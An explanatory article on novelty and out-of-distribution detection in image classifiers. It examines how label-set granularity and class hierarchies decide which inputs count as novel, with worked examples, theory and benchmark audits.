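# What Counts as a Novel Class: How Label Sets and Class Hierarchies Draw the Line in Novelty Detection

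## What does a novelty detector decide, and how does the label set enter?

Novelty detection is the task of recognizing when an input belongs to none of a machine-learning classifier's classes. An image classifier assigns each picture to a class from a fixed list, its label set, which the task's designer chose in advance. The list normally has no entry for "none of these", so a classifier for food photographs will label a selfie as some dish, an example from the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). A novelty detector is an extra component meant to catch the selfie before the classifier labels it.

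Researchers also call the task out-of-distribution detection, or open-set recognition when the system must still classify familiar inputs correctly. In benchmarks, a detector should accept in-distribution (ID) inputs and flag out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Someone has to decide which inputs are which, and that decision depends heavily on the granularity of the label set, meaning how finely it divides its subject. A label set might have one class for all dogs, for example, or one for each of a hundred breeds.

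### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one number per class, a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the prediction. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, to test whether an input is familiar. They did not trust the probability itself. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But unfamiliar inputs tended to get lower values than familiar ones, and a detector needs only the ranking. One minus the largest probability therefore works as a novelty score.

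The maximum logit score skips the softmax step and takes the negative of the largest logit. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to address a problem with finely divided label sets. Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks gives a photograph the logits 5, 1 and 0. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of about 0.98, so the softmax novelty score, one minus the largest probability, is 0.02. Now split "dog" into two similar-looking breeds, each with a logit of 5. Each breed gets a probability of about 0.49 and the softmax novelty score rises to 0.51, but the largest logit is still 5. Retraining a real network would change the logits too. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that with hundreds of overlapping classes, a familiar image can look novel merely because its exact class is hard to determine.

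A detector flags an input as novel if its score is at or above a threshold, and accepts it otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about forty detection methods, uses this rule and leaves the threshold to be chosen for each application. Comparing detectors therefore requires measures that do not depend on a single arbitrary threshold.

A small example shows how the two usual measures work. Suppose a detector gives novelty scores to 20 photographs from known classes and 5 from novel ones. Eighteen of the known-class photographs score below 0.30, and the other two score 0.45 and 0.80. The novel-class photographs score 0.35, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85.

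AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random known one, with a tie counted as half. The five novel and 20 known photographs form 100 pairs. The novel photographs score higher than 18, 18, 19, 19 and 20 of the known ones, so the novel photograph scores higher in 94 of the 100 pairs and the AUROC is 94%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

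To compute the false positive rate at 95% true positives, one sets the threshold so that 95% of the known inputs pass, then measures the share of novel inputs that also pass. With the threshold just above 0.45, 19 of the 20 known photographs pass. The novel ones at 0.35 and 0.40 also pass, so the rate is 40%. A lower rate is better, and a detector with an AUROC of 94% can evidently do rather badly on this measure.

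*In or Out?* (2023) follows the common convention and defines both measures with the known inputs as the "positives". Zhang and colleagues treat the novel inputs as positives. The threshold must then flag at least 95% of the novel photographs, which here means all five, and the errors are the two known photographs flagged by mistake, 10% of the known ones. So the same detector on the same data scores 40% or 10%, depending on the convention. The AUROC is the same under both, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted.

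Both measures assume that somebody has already marked every test input as known or novel. A high AUROC means that the detector agrees with the marking, whether or not the marking was sensible.

### Where the labels come in

The marking normally rests on a distinction between two kinds of change. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the standard definitions. Semantic shift occurs when the training labels and the test labels do not intersect:

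Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of images changes, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while the relation between image and label stays the same, P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x). A blurry photograph of a dog is an example. It is still a dog, as Zhang and colleagues remark, so a detector for new classes should not flag it.

The definition of semantic shift refers only to labels, not to the image x. Changing the list of training labels therefore changes which inputs are novel, even if the images stay the same.

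Comparing label names is not enough to decide whether a class is novel. A literal comparison would make a whippet novel to any classifier whose labels include "dog" but not "whippet", so somebody has to supply the knowledge that whippets are dogs. Researchers sometimes miss such overlaps. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, reports that researchers tested receipts as novel when the known class "budget" already contained them.

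A class hierarchy, or taxonomy, records such relations by placing narrower classes inside broader ones. A broader class is called a hypernym of the classes inside it, and those classes are its hyponyms. For example, "dog" is a hypernym of "whippet" and a hyponym of "animal". Much of the work on images takes its hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

Most of the evidence comes from a few image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images in ten broad classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, with all dogs in one class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, which are arranged in groups of five. For example, the "flowers" group contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips.

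ImageNet-21K contains photographs for about 21,000 entries in the WordNet tree. The tree comes with the collection, which makes it convenient for measuring how far apart two classes are. ImageNet-1K is a subset with about 1.2 million training images and 1,000 classes, many of which are single dog breeds.

iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals with species as labels. Researchers often use part of it as a source of novel inputs for ImageNet classifiers, though Yang and colleagues in *ImageNet-OOD* complain that its subject matter is too narrow to stand for the variety of the real world.

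Novel classes can be near the known ones or far from them. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes the usual idea of near novelty as similar labels and a similar style of image. CIFAR-100 is near for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, while CIFAR-10 is far for one trained on handwritten digits. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) creates near novelty by splitting each group in CIFAR-100 into two known classes and three novel ones. A classifier might then be trained on orchids and tulips and tested on roses as a novel class.

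Papers measure similarity in different ways, however. Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets for CIFAR by meaning and image content. They find ImageNet's thousand classes too diverse for this, so for ImageNet they count as near the test sets that were hard for detectors in practice. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows this arrangement. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures distances with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and uses a clustering algorithm to form near, middle and far groups. This changes where some test sets fall. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographed house numbers is in the far group of Zhang and colleagues but in the middle group here.

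On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 76.0% on near novelty and 85.2% on far novelty for the maximum softmax probability. The maximum logit gets 76.5% and 89.6%. The gap between near and far is partly built in, since the two groups were defined by difficulty. Switching to the maximum logit helps a good deal with far inputs but hardly at all with near ones. The original experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues suggest the same pattern. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the switch raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%, but most of the test inputs were noise, blobs and textures. On photographs of other kinds of scene, the AUROC rose from 61% to 64%.

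### One photograph, three classifiers

Suppose we show three classifiers with different label sets a photograph of a whippet, a slim racing dog that looks like a small greyhound. We also show them a photograph of a horse for comparison.

| Label set | Whippet | Horse |
|---|---|---|
| animal, vehicle | known (animal) | known (animal) |
| dog, cat, truck | known (dog) | novel |
| 100 dog breeds, whippet not among them | novel | novel |

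The images are the same in every row, but the correct decisions change with the label set. A detector should accept the whippet in the first two rows and reject it in the third, and it should accept the horse only in the first. The people who wrote the label sets determined these answers, though they probably weren't thinking about whippets when they wrote the first two.

The survey by Yang and colleagues gives an example of deliberately choosing what a class includes. For a detector of everything that is not a hotdog, they recommend treating "hotdog" as a single class that covers both French and American hotdogs. Another designer, whose detector had to check items on a menu, could reasonably treat the two as separate classes.

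Even with a fixed label set, it can be unclear whether a class is new. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". The boundary it learns might separate animals from vehicles just as well. A cat is a new class according to the label list, but given that boundary it may be closer to covariate shift, as an unfamiliar kind of animal, and they regard the case as ambiguous. The training labels also affect what a detector can detect, because they limit the differences to which a network becomes sensitive, as Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*.

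### Three senses of "novel"

Outside machine learning, "novel" usually means "never met before". Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, a review that spans psychology and computing, start from that sense: to detect novelty is to look through memory and fail to find the thing there. On this view novelty depends on who is looking. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, call it "an agent-specific concept", an agent being any system that perceives and acts. They compare an input with the training examples of each class in turn and take the smallest difference as its degree of novelty:

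μ(x, D) = min(μ(x, D₁), …, μ(x, D_k))

In their example, a learner has a class "animal" but has seen only dogs and chickens. A tiger is novel because the learner has never seen one, but it can still go into the class "animal". They say that whether it should depends on the application or the agent. In a later version, *AI Autonomy* (2022), Liu, Mazumder and colleagues call a never-seen tiger "absolutely" novel, in contrast to a familiar thing in an odd place, such as a deer in a crowded city street. By the definition of semantic shift, the same tiger is not novel, because its label, "animal", is already in the label set.

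An input can be novel because its class is absent from the label set, because nothing like it was in the training data, or because the model does not recognise it and its novelty score crosses the threshold. An input can easily be novel in one of these senses but not in another. The classifier for dogs, cats and trucks has a label for a whippet, "dog", even if its training photographs included no whippets. The classifier for 100 breeds has no whippet label, but a few whippets may have been labelled as greyhounds in its training data, and the model may answer "greyhound" with high confidence. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) gives a real example, rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. ImageNet has no class for it, though models may have been trained on images with similar features.

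In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) draw related distinctions more formally. A state of the world is novel if its dissimilarity from everything in the agent's past experience exceeds a threshold δ. An observation is novel if the sensor data meets the same test. An input is novel to the agent if the agent cannot match it to any of its internal states, or matches it to a special state reserved for novelties. A whippet that the agent confidently misreads as a greyhound is therefore not novel to the agent, even if it is new to the agent's world. Boult and colleagues call such a miss "ignored" novelty and a false alarm "faux" novelty.

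Defining novelty by past experience instead of a list of labels still requires a choice about what counts as new. Every photograph is new in its exact pixels, so "never seen before" has to mean "not similar enough to anything seen before", and Boult and colleagues make both the measure of dissimilarity and the threshold depend on the task. A system for identifying breeds at a dog show would need different settings for whippets than a traffic camera would. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whose work Barto and colleagues discuss, held that any new experience resembles earlier ones to some degree. For example, a man taller than any seen before still fits on the familiar scale of height.

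Most benchmarks nevertheless define novelty by the label set, because it is the same for every model trained on it. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) points out that if novelty depends on experience, two agents cannot face the "same" novelty unless they have identical pasts. Some recent work still defines novelty by the individual model and requires detectors to flag whatever that model gets wrong, including photographs of known classes that it misclassifies. Yang and colleagues report in *ImageNet-OOD* that studies using this rule consistently find that no newer detector beats maximum softmax probability, a method from 2016.

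## Is an unseen dog breed novel to a classifier that only knows dogs?

Suppose a classifier is trained on many kinds of object, including collies, huskies and chihuahuas that are all labelled "dog", and is then shown a beagle. The label "dog" covers the beagle, but a benchmark that goes by class names might well list it as novel. *Semantic or Covariate?* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), since revised as *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, uses this case to argue that the usual definition of semantic shift is ambiguous.

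They address this by using the training data, not the class names, to decide which features are semantic. Features that separate the known classes from one another are semantic, and all others are covariate.

### The directions that separate the known classes

The theory treats an image as a list of d numbers, its features, and so as a point in d-dimensional space. Each known class is a round cloud of points, a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, around a centre μ. For k known classes, the Semantic Difference Space is

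S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃, …, μ_{k−1} − μ_k}

The span S contains every direction formed by scaling and adding these differences. The directions at right angles to S make up the covariate space. All the known centres have the same covariate component, because the difference between any two of them lies in S. S has at most k − 1 dimensions, so with two classes it is a single line, however many features the images have.

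Long and colleagues prove a theorem about linear classifiers, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of the features. If the centres of two clouds of the assumed shape have the same projection onto S, the trained classifier produces exactly the same distribution of outputs for both. When one cloud is a known class and the other is a novel one, no detector that uses only those outputs can do better than guessing.

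The proof tracks how the weights change during training. A covariate feature has the same average in every known class, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Training normally includes a small penalty of strength λ on large weights. With a learning rate of η, each step multiplies the size of a covariate weight by at most √(1 − ηλ), which is slightly less than one, so the weight shrinks towards zero. The proof also assumes that the classifier predicts all classes equally often on average, and that no weight has the opposite sign to the covariance between its feature and the predicted probability of its class.

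### A worked example

Suppose images have only two features, with dogs centred on (2, 0) and vehicles on (−2, 0). S is then the horizontal axis. If the classes are equally common and each has unit spread, the best possible classifier gives a point (x, y) the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)) of being a dog. This probability does not depend on y, so a new breed centred on (2, 3) gets the same probability as a typical dog, 0.9997.

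If we relabel the dogs as two breeds, centred on (2, 1) and (2, −1), the breeds differ vertically, so S becomes the whole plane. The best classifier's logits are 2x + y − 2.5 and 2x − y − 2.5 for the two breeds and −2x − 2 for vehicles. The largest softmax probability at three points is as follows.

| Point | One class for dogs | Two breeds |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), halfway between the breeds | 0.9997 | 0.50 |
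| (2, 1), centre of a known breed | 0.9997 | 0.88 |
| (2, 3), beyond that breed | 0.9997 | 0.998 |

With two breeds in the label set, an unseen breed at (2, 0) looks novel because the classifier scores neither known breed clearly above the other. An unseen breed at (2, 3) looks more familiar than the known breed next to it. Using the maximum logit gives the same wrong ordering, since the largest logit is 4.5 at (2, 3) and only 2.5 at (2, 1). Detecting an unseen breed from the outputs requires a shift within S, but such a shift doesn't guarantee detection.

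This matters for the definition Long and colleagues propose in place of the usual one. They call a novel class "tractable" if its centre, projected onto S, is at least a squared distance δ from every known centre. The point (2, 3) is farther from the known breeds than (2, 0) is, so it satisfies the definition even with a larger δ, yet it is the one the usual scores miss. The definition guarantees that a novel class's outputs differ from those of the known classes, but not that its novelty score is higher.

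Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the same complaint about detectors in general. They argue that uncertainty about which known class to choose differs from evidence that the input belongs to none of them. On ImageNet classifiers, they found that logit-based detectors did about as well as guessing on a class of striped textures. Detectors can also mistake familiar photographs for novel ones. When an ImageNet photograph contained objects from several known classes, the classifiers' predictions were uncertain, and the AUROC for telling such photographs from novel ones was only about 60%.

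More training data doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues trained a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that also estimated the uncertainty in its weights. As the training set grew, that uncertainty shrank and detection got worse, approaching the level of an ordinary classifier.

### From linear classifiers to neural networks

A detector could also ignore the classifier's outputs and measure how far an input lies from the known classes. The theorem doesn't cover such detectors. In the example with one dog class, the point (2, 3) is three units from the centre of the dogs, so a detector with access to the raw features would easily flag it. With a neural network, detection depends on whether the learned features still contain the vertical direction.

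Long and colleagues give a partial answer for non-linear networks. They divide the features into semantic ones, on which the correct output depends, and covariate ones, on which it doesn't. They then limit how strongly the network can react to a covariate feature c. Across a region of inputs, the slope of the output along c cannot stay above

4ε / (P · κ · m · w²)

Here ε is the training loss, P is the share of the training data in the region, m is the lowest density of c there, w is the region's width along c, and κ measures how steeply the loss rises with the error. If the loss is low and the training data cover many breeds densely, the output can't vary much with breed.

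The proof assumes that the features are independent, which is rarely true of real animals, whose coats, ears and sizes vary together. The limit also becomes useless where training data are scarce, because P and m are then close to zero, so a network might still react to a dog that looks unlike any in its training set. The limit again applies only to the output, so it doesn't show what the earlier layers contain.

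### What happened with real photographs

Long and colleagues ran synthetic experiments with four features, of which only the first two differ between the four known classes. When they moved a novel cluster away from a known class along the other two features, three detectors scored between 50.6% and 51.8% AUROC. When they moved it along the first feature, the AUROC rose to between 73% and 80%. However, this second move placed the cluster exactly halfway between two known classes, which is the favourable case in the example above. An equal move in the opposite direction should have made the novel cluster look more familiar than the known class.

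Their main experiment uses the dogs in ImageNet-1K, which they count as 126 classes. They kept 100 breeds as known and held out the other 26. They trained one ResNet-18 on the 100 breeds as separate classes. For a second ResNet-18, they merged the 100 breeds into a single class, "dog", and added 99 non-dog classes, so that it also had 100 classes. They then tested ten detectors on the held-out breeds and on objects other than dogs.

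The table gives AUROCs averaged over nine training runs for four of the ten detectors. The energy score is based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. The nearest-neighbour detector measures an image's distance to similar training images in the network's feature space, and GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients.

| Detector | New breed, dogs merged | New breed, breeds separate | New object, dogs merged | New object, breeds separate |
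|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51.6% | 73.9% | 80.9% | 95.2% |
| Energy | 52.5% | 76.2% | 80.8% | 97.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 50.4% | 75.2% | 74.7% | 97.9% |
| GradNorm | 50.3% | 59.9% | 60.6% | 94.3% |

With the dogs merged, none of the ten detectors got above 53% on new breeds. Five methods that alter the training also stayed between 50% and 53%. Holding out a different set of 26 breeds made no difference. The nearest-neighbour result is the most telling, because that detector uses the network's features rather than its outputs and still did no better than guessing. In the network trained on separate breeds, most of the held-out breeds fell into the gaps between known ones, which explains why detection worked there at all, although a detector that scores 75% is still wrong about one pair in four.

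The breed network was also very good at detecting objects other than dogs, though it was never trained to distinguish dogs from anything else. Long and colleagues suggest that such objects have none of the features that separate breeds and so end up far from all of them. The breed network appeared to do better than the merged network, but their tasks were different. The breed network only had to separate objects such as ice cream from dogs, while the merged network was also trained on 99 other classes, some of which may resemble the new object.

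The merged network was trained on different images, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of label granularity. Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping all the ImageNet-1K images and replacing each label with its parent in the class tree. Detection got worse overall with the coarser labels, though the size of the drop varied between detectors.

Label sets can also differ in which property of the images they describe, rather than in how finely they divide them. DomainNet contains images of the same kinds of object in several styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. Long and colleagues trained networks to classify either 300 kinds of object or the styles, and tested them on 50 new kinds of object. Detectors scored 62% to 75% on the networks trained on objects, and 50% to 53% on those trained on styles.

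The results for Quickdraw, a set of quick line doodles in a new style, fit the theory less well. On networks trained to recognise objects, detectors identified the doodles with AUROCs between 75% and 94%, although the training labels did not distinguish styles. If style were purely covariate, the linear theorem would predict about 50%. Perhaps the doodles leave out details the network uses to recognise objects, so that a change of style is also a change within S. Or they may lie so far from the training images that the non-linear limit is no longer very informative.

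### The dog, the vehicle and the cat

Two known classes give only one direction for S, which leaves a great deal undetermined. This creates the puzzle that Yang and colleagues pose about showing a cat to a classifier for dogs and vehicles. Dogs are the only animals in its training set, so the data cannot determine which of the two boundaries it learns.

They call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift" and compare it to a subclass dominating the data for a broader class, as if someone had collected pictures of animals and ended up with only dogs. They excluded such cases from their benchmark.

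Li and colleagues tested a similar case. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then checked whether a detector would flag dogs as novel. The detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class centre, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies. Its AUROC was 53.7%, where 50% is chance. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, so the class labelled "cat" worked more like "animal".

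An explicit class for "anything else" helped only a little in another of their experiments. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the network learned cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

It would be strange to call a dog a known class for a network that learned "cat" just because the dog falls inside the network's learned boundary. A person who asked for cats and got a dog would call it a mistake. If the boundary decided what was known, an empty lawn would count as a known dog for a network that recognised dogs by the grass behind them.

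The ambiguity arises partly because ordinary training leaves out the label's meaning. A person who reads the label "dog" knows that cats don't belong, but the classifier is trained only on a class number, which would be the same if the designer had written "animal". Whether a cat is novel therefore depends on the designer's choice of word, which isn't part of the training data.

### Undetectable does not mean known

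Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift should depend on the characteristics of the training data rather than on object classes. On that view, a benchmark shouldn't count the beagle as OOD for a network that learned all dogs as one class, because we couldn't expect any detector built on that network to flag it.

The conclusion about the beagle is right, but for a simpler reason. A beagle is a dog, so "dog" is a correct answer and there is nothing to flag. The cat that passes for a dog is just as hard to detect, but "dog" is the wrong answer for it. A rule based only on detectability treats the two cases alike.

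The rule makes sense for comparing detectors. If all ten score about 50% on a test, the test can't be used to rank them, but the result is still useful to someone choosing a classifier. A breed registry that needs to detect unfamiliar breeds would learn that it should train a network on breeds instead of using one trained on "dog". Removing the test from the benchmark would hide this. What a model should flag depends on its users' needs and the harm a missed novelty would do them, not on what its training allows it to detect.

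The line between tractable and intractable also has no obvious place. In the synthetic data, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose gradually from 59% to 81% as the novel cluster moved away from the known class, so any value of δ along the way would be a convention.

### How much breed information survives training?

Networks sometimes keep distinctions that their labels leave out. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. Late in training, the features of images with the same label normally converge almost to a point, which is called neural collapse. This happened here too, but on closer inspection each of the five clusters consisted of two smaller ones.

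The researchers used a clustering algorithm to split each pair, then trained a linear classifier on the same features with the resulting clusters as labels. The classifier recovered the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy, about as accurate as a network trained on all ten labels from the start. The small clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

This may not carry over to the merged dogs in ImageNet, because two breeds look much more alike than an airplane and a dog. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained on the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100, the features of crabs mixed with those of lobsters, and the features of bicycles with those of motorcycles. Buses and trains stayed separate from bicycles. Classes in random groups separated much more cleanly than those in natural groups. The network mostly lost the distinctions between similar subclasses, which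 are the ones a breed detector would need. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design.

A detector may not use all the information in a network's features that distinguishes known images from novel ones. To measure how much of this information is there, Long and colleagues train a linear classifier on the features, using labelled examples of both known and novel images. They call this the OOD Separability Probe. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of the best of ten ordinary detectors, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

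| Test images | Best detector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard: new classes similar to the known ones | 77.2% | 96.8% |
| NINCO: new classes from hand-picked images | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| iNaturalist: plants | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet-C: corrupted images of known classes | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet-V2: new photographs of known classes | 58.9% | 66.5% |

The gap is largest for SSB-hard. A network trained on a thousand fairly fine-grained classes evidently has features that separate many similar new classes from the old ones, but the detectors don't use them. Even with only 10% of the novel images for training, the probe reached 95.4% on SSB-hard.

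The probe uses information about the novel images that no real detector has in advance. Li and colleagues tested how much such information helps by restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the directions in feature space that worked best for a particular set of novel images. Its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set worked poorly for others. For example, choosing them for the ImageNet-OOD images made the detector worse at finding textures and the plants of iNaturalist.

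The ImageNet-C result shows why separability can't define novelty. The probe separates corrupted photographs from clean ones almost perfectly, but a noisy picture of a dog still belongs to a known class. Long and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet-1K may have brought unintended factors into the Semantic Difference Space. A detector that used all the information in the features would flag noisy pictures as well as new breeds.

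Training without labels is another way to keep distinctions that the label set leaves out. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2, a large network trained on internet images without class labels. A linear classifier trained on its features, using both known and novel images from ImageNet-OOD, still fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC. That benchmark excludes living things, so the result doesn't measure how well DINOv2 separates dog breeds.

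*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares training with and without labels more directly. In its illustration, the known classes are two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx, and the novel class is a third breed, Scottish Fold. Without labels, a network may group all three together. Breed labels pull each known breed into its own tight group and can leave the new one outside. A dog is easy to separate from the cats with or without labels.

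They formalise this by treating images as points in a network. Without labels, links connect altered copies of the same image, such as crops and blurred versions. Labels add links between images of the same class. A bound on the benefit of labels grows with the strength of the links between known and novel images, so labels should help most with near novelty. The bound compares upper limits on the error with and without labels, so it doesn't by itself show that the actual error falls.

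Their experiments on CIFAR-100 support this. They trained a ResNet-18 with and without the 100 class labels, then fitted a linear classifier to separate known from novel images. When the novel images came from CIFAR-10, which is near novelty, training with the labels raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0%. On five sets of far novelty, the labels changed the AUROC by at most 0.15 points, since it was already above 99% without them.

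That linear classifier was fitted on other images from the same novel set. When Du and colleagues fitted it on unrelated random images instead, labels raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 12.3 points, but it was still only 67.7%. Features learned without labels can thus keep much fine detail, but a detector will still perform poorly if it has no information about which details matter. The experiment used fine labels throughout, so it doesn't show that labels as coarse as "dog" would help with new breeds.

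A detector can avoid labels by modelling how common each kind of image is and flagging the rare ones, but a model that fits the known data better can be worse at detecting novel data. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which known inputs are numbers spread around 0 and novel ones are numbers spread around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred correctly on 0 scores numbers as more novel the farther they are from 0, and its AUROC is about 86%. A model centred very far to the left fits the known data badly, but it scores larger numbers as more novel, and its AUROC is 92%. If the novel numbers were spread around −2 instead, the best model would be centred far to the right. The known numbers are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to choose between the two models.

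## What did people find when they checked the images in novelty benchmarks?

For years, researchers who built novelty benchmarks often took the shortcut of labeling one image collection known and all the others novel. When several groups later checked the images, they found that more than half of the "novel" images in some popular test sets showed a known class.

### CIFAR dogs and ImageNet dogs

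One common test used CIFAR-10 as the known set and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, as the novel one. CIFAR-10 has a single class for cats and another for dogs, while Tiny ImageNet has tabby, Persian and Egyptian cats and six breeds of dog. To get a perfect score, a detector had to accept dogs from CIFAR-10 but flag dogs from Tiny ImageNet as novel.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, re-sorted the images by what they show. They moved whole classes, such as the cats and dogs, to the known side, then searched the remaining classes for pictures that contained a known object. They moved 1,207 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images when CIFAR-10 was the known set and 2,502 when it was CIFAR-100. For LSUN, a collection of scenes, they moved 2 of 10,000 images with CIFAR-10 and 2,429 with CIFAR-100, presumably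 because CIFAR-100 has classes such as "bridge", "house" and "bed".

The AUROCs of three detectors on Tiny ImageNet fell from above 99% to between 88.8% and 90.4%, and their false positive rates at 95% true positives rose from under 2% to between 51% and 69%. Moving so few images can have such a large effect because a detector must accept 95% of the known images as known, and there are now 11,207 of them. Even if it accepts all 10,000 CIFAR photographs, it must also accept 647 of the 1,207 images from Tiny ImageNet, or about 54%. A detector that judges images by their source and ignores their content will then accept about 54% of the novel Tiny ImageNet images too.

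Yang and colleagues conclude that the detectors had responded to small differences between the collections and not to the classes. That is plausible, but the relabelling probably doesn't explain the whole drop. MCD, a method that trains two classifiers to differ on extra images, went from an AUROC of 99.9% to 88.9%. On the counts above, the AUROC would still be about 89.1% even if every relabelled image looked more novel than every truly novel one. Perhaps the two tests also prepared the images differently. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) complain in *OpenOOD* that papers do this even when they use the same benchmark.

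The 2021 relabelling left all of CIFAR-100 as novel relative to CIFAR-10. That includes CIFAR-100's pickup trucks, even though CIFAR-10 has a "truck" class. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the collection's home page, that "truck" covers only big trucks and that neither "truck" nor "automobile" includes pickups. A pickup is therefore novel under the labelling instructions, although it would be known by the dictionary definition of "truck". Somebody who sees only the class names can't tell which definition applies.

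Researchers have also cleaned Tiny ImageNet in different ways. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* drops a class if it matches a CIFAR-100 class or lies below one in WordNet, as "bullet train" lies below "train". This removes 42 of the 200 classes, or about 2,100 of the 10,000 test images, compared with the 2,502 images above. *OpenOOD* adopts the counts from 2021 but deletes the overlapping images instead of counting them as known. Deleting them removes a useful test of whether a detector built on CIFAR dogs accepts dogs from another collection.

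### Mismatched labels in training

Overlap also causes problems in training. Some methods train a network to make low-confidence predictions on every image in an extra set. When Yang and colleagues did this to a CIFAR-10 classifier with images from Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9% to 91.9%. They attribute the drop to extra images of known objects, such as dogs, because the network was being trained to make low-confidence predictions on classes it was supposed to recognize.

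Their remedy groups all the images by similarity. If more than 80% of a group consists of labelled images from one CIFAR-10 class, the unlabelled images in the group get that label too. Together with an extra training task, this raised the accuracy to 92.9% and the average AUROC from 88.9% to 93.8%. With CIFAR-100's finer classes, the AUROC rose only from 78.5% to 79.6%.

Fang, Easwaran and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution Detection* that such grouping overlooks differences in granularity, such as the one between "cat" in CIFAR-10 and "tabby cat" in Tiny ImageNet. Their method links each image to its nearest neighbours in feature space, then cuts the weak links to form separate clusters. It links these clusters in further rounds, so several kinds of cat can end up together. If labelled images make up a large enough share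 of a cluster, the method gives the unlabelled ones the cluster's most common label. Fang and colleagues report much lower false positive rates than earlier methods on the relabelled benchmarks.

A similarity-based method can detect that Persian cats look like the cats in CIFAR-10, but not whether the designer wanted them in that class. Pickups look a good deal like big trucks, so such a method could easily label them "truck", against Krizhevsky's instructions.

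### Four hundred images from each dataset

Finding novel images is harder for ImageNet-1K, because its thousand classes cover so many of the things people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each dataset commonly used for this purpose. They counted an image as known if it showed an object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background, and they ignored unclear cases.

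| Dataset | Contents | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | living things from iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | other ImageNet classes | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | other ImageNet classes | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | other ImageNet classes | 38.2% |
| Textures | objects with patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | other ImageNet classes | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 4.9% |
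| iNaturalist plants | plants | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the larger shares are accurate to within about five percentage points. These shares are surprising because the curators had tried to keep known classes out. The version of Places in the table was supposed to contain only scenes absent from ImageNet-1K, and *OpenOOD* had described Species and ImageNet-O as carefully curated in this respect.

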